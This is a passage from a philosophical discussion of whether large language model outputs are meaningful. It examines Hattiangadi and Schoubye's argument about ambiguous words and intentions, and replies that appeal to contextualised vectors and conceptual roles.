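Ambiguous words make the externalist account harder to apply, because a word like "bat" has two histories in the same community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the speaker's intention determines which one applies. If Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment in a window for the animal and announces that a bat is stuck there, most people would judge that what she said was false. She must therefore have been talking about the animal, even though her listeners could all see the equipment and had good reason to think she meant that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model has no intentions, nothing determines which kind of bat its sentence is about.

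Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models lack suitable intentions, partly on the grounds that "bat" gets the same vector whichever meaning is relevant. That is true of the initial vector but not of the contextualised ones, which differ between contexts and affect the model's predictions. The mistake matters because they don't require intentions to be conscious and allow for implicit ones, which consist in connections between internal representations and behaviour. An internal state that distinguished the animal from the equipment and influenced what the model wrote would be at least a candidate for an implicit intention, so sense discrimination could be relevant evidence on their account.

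For them, telling senses apart would not be enough to know what a word means. They also argue that a model trained to predict tokens could at most intend to predict tokens, and that it has no implicit beliefs about what expressions mean. Piantadosi and Hill would answer that a model's internal states have conceptual roles, and that its sentences express whatever meaning those roles provide.

The evidence is also limited because most of the experiments on word senses measured the vector of a word that the model had read, rather than one it was about to write. When a left-to-right model writes "bat", it selects the word using its vector at the previous position, and computes a contextualised vector for "bat" only afterwards. To find out whether the sense (animal or equipment) was already fixed when the model selected the word, researchers would have to examine that earlier vector.
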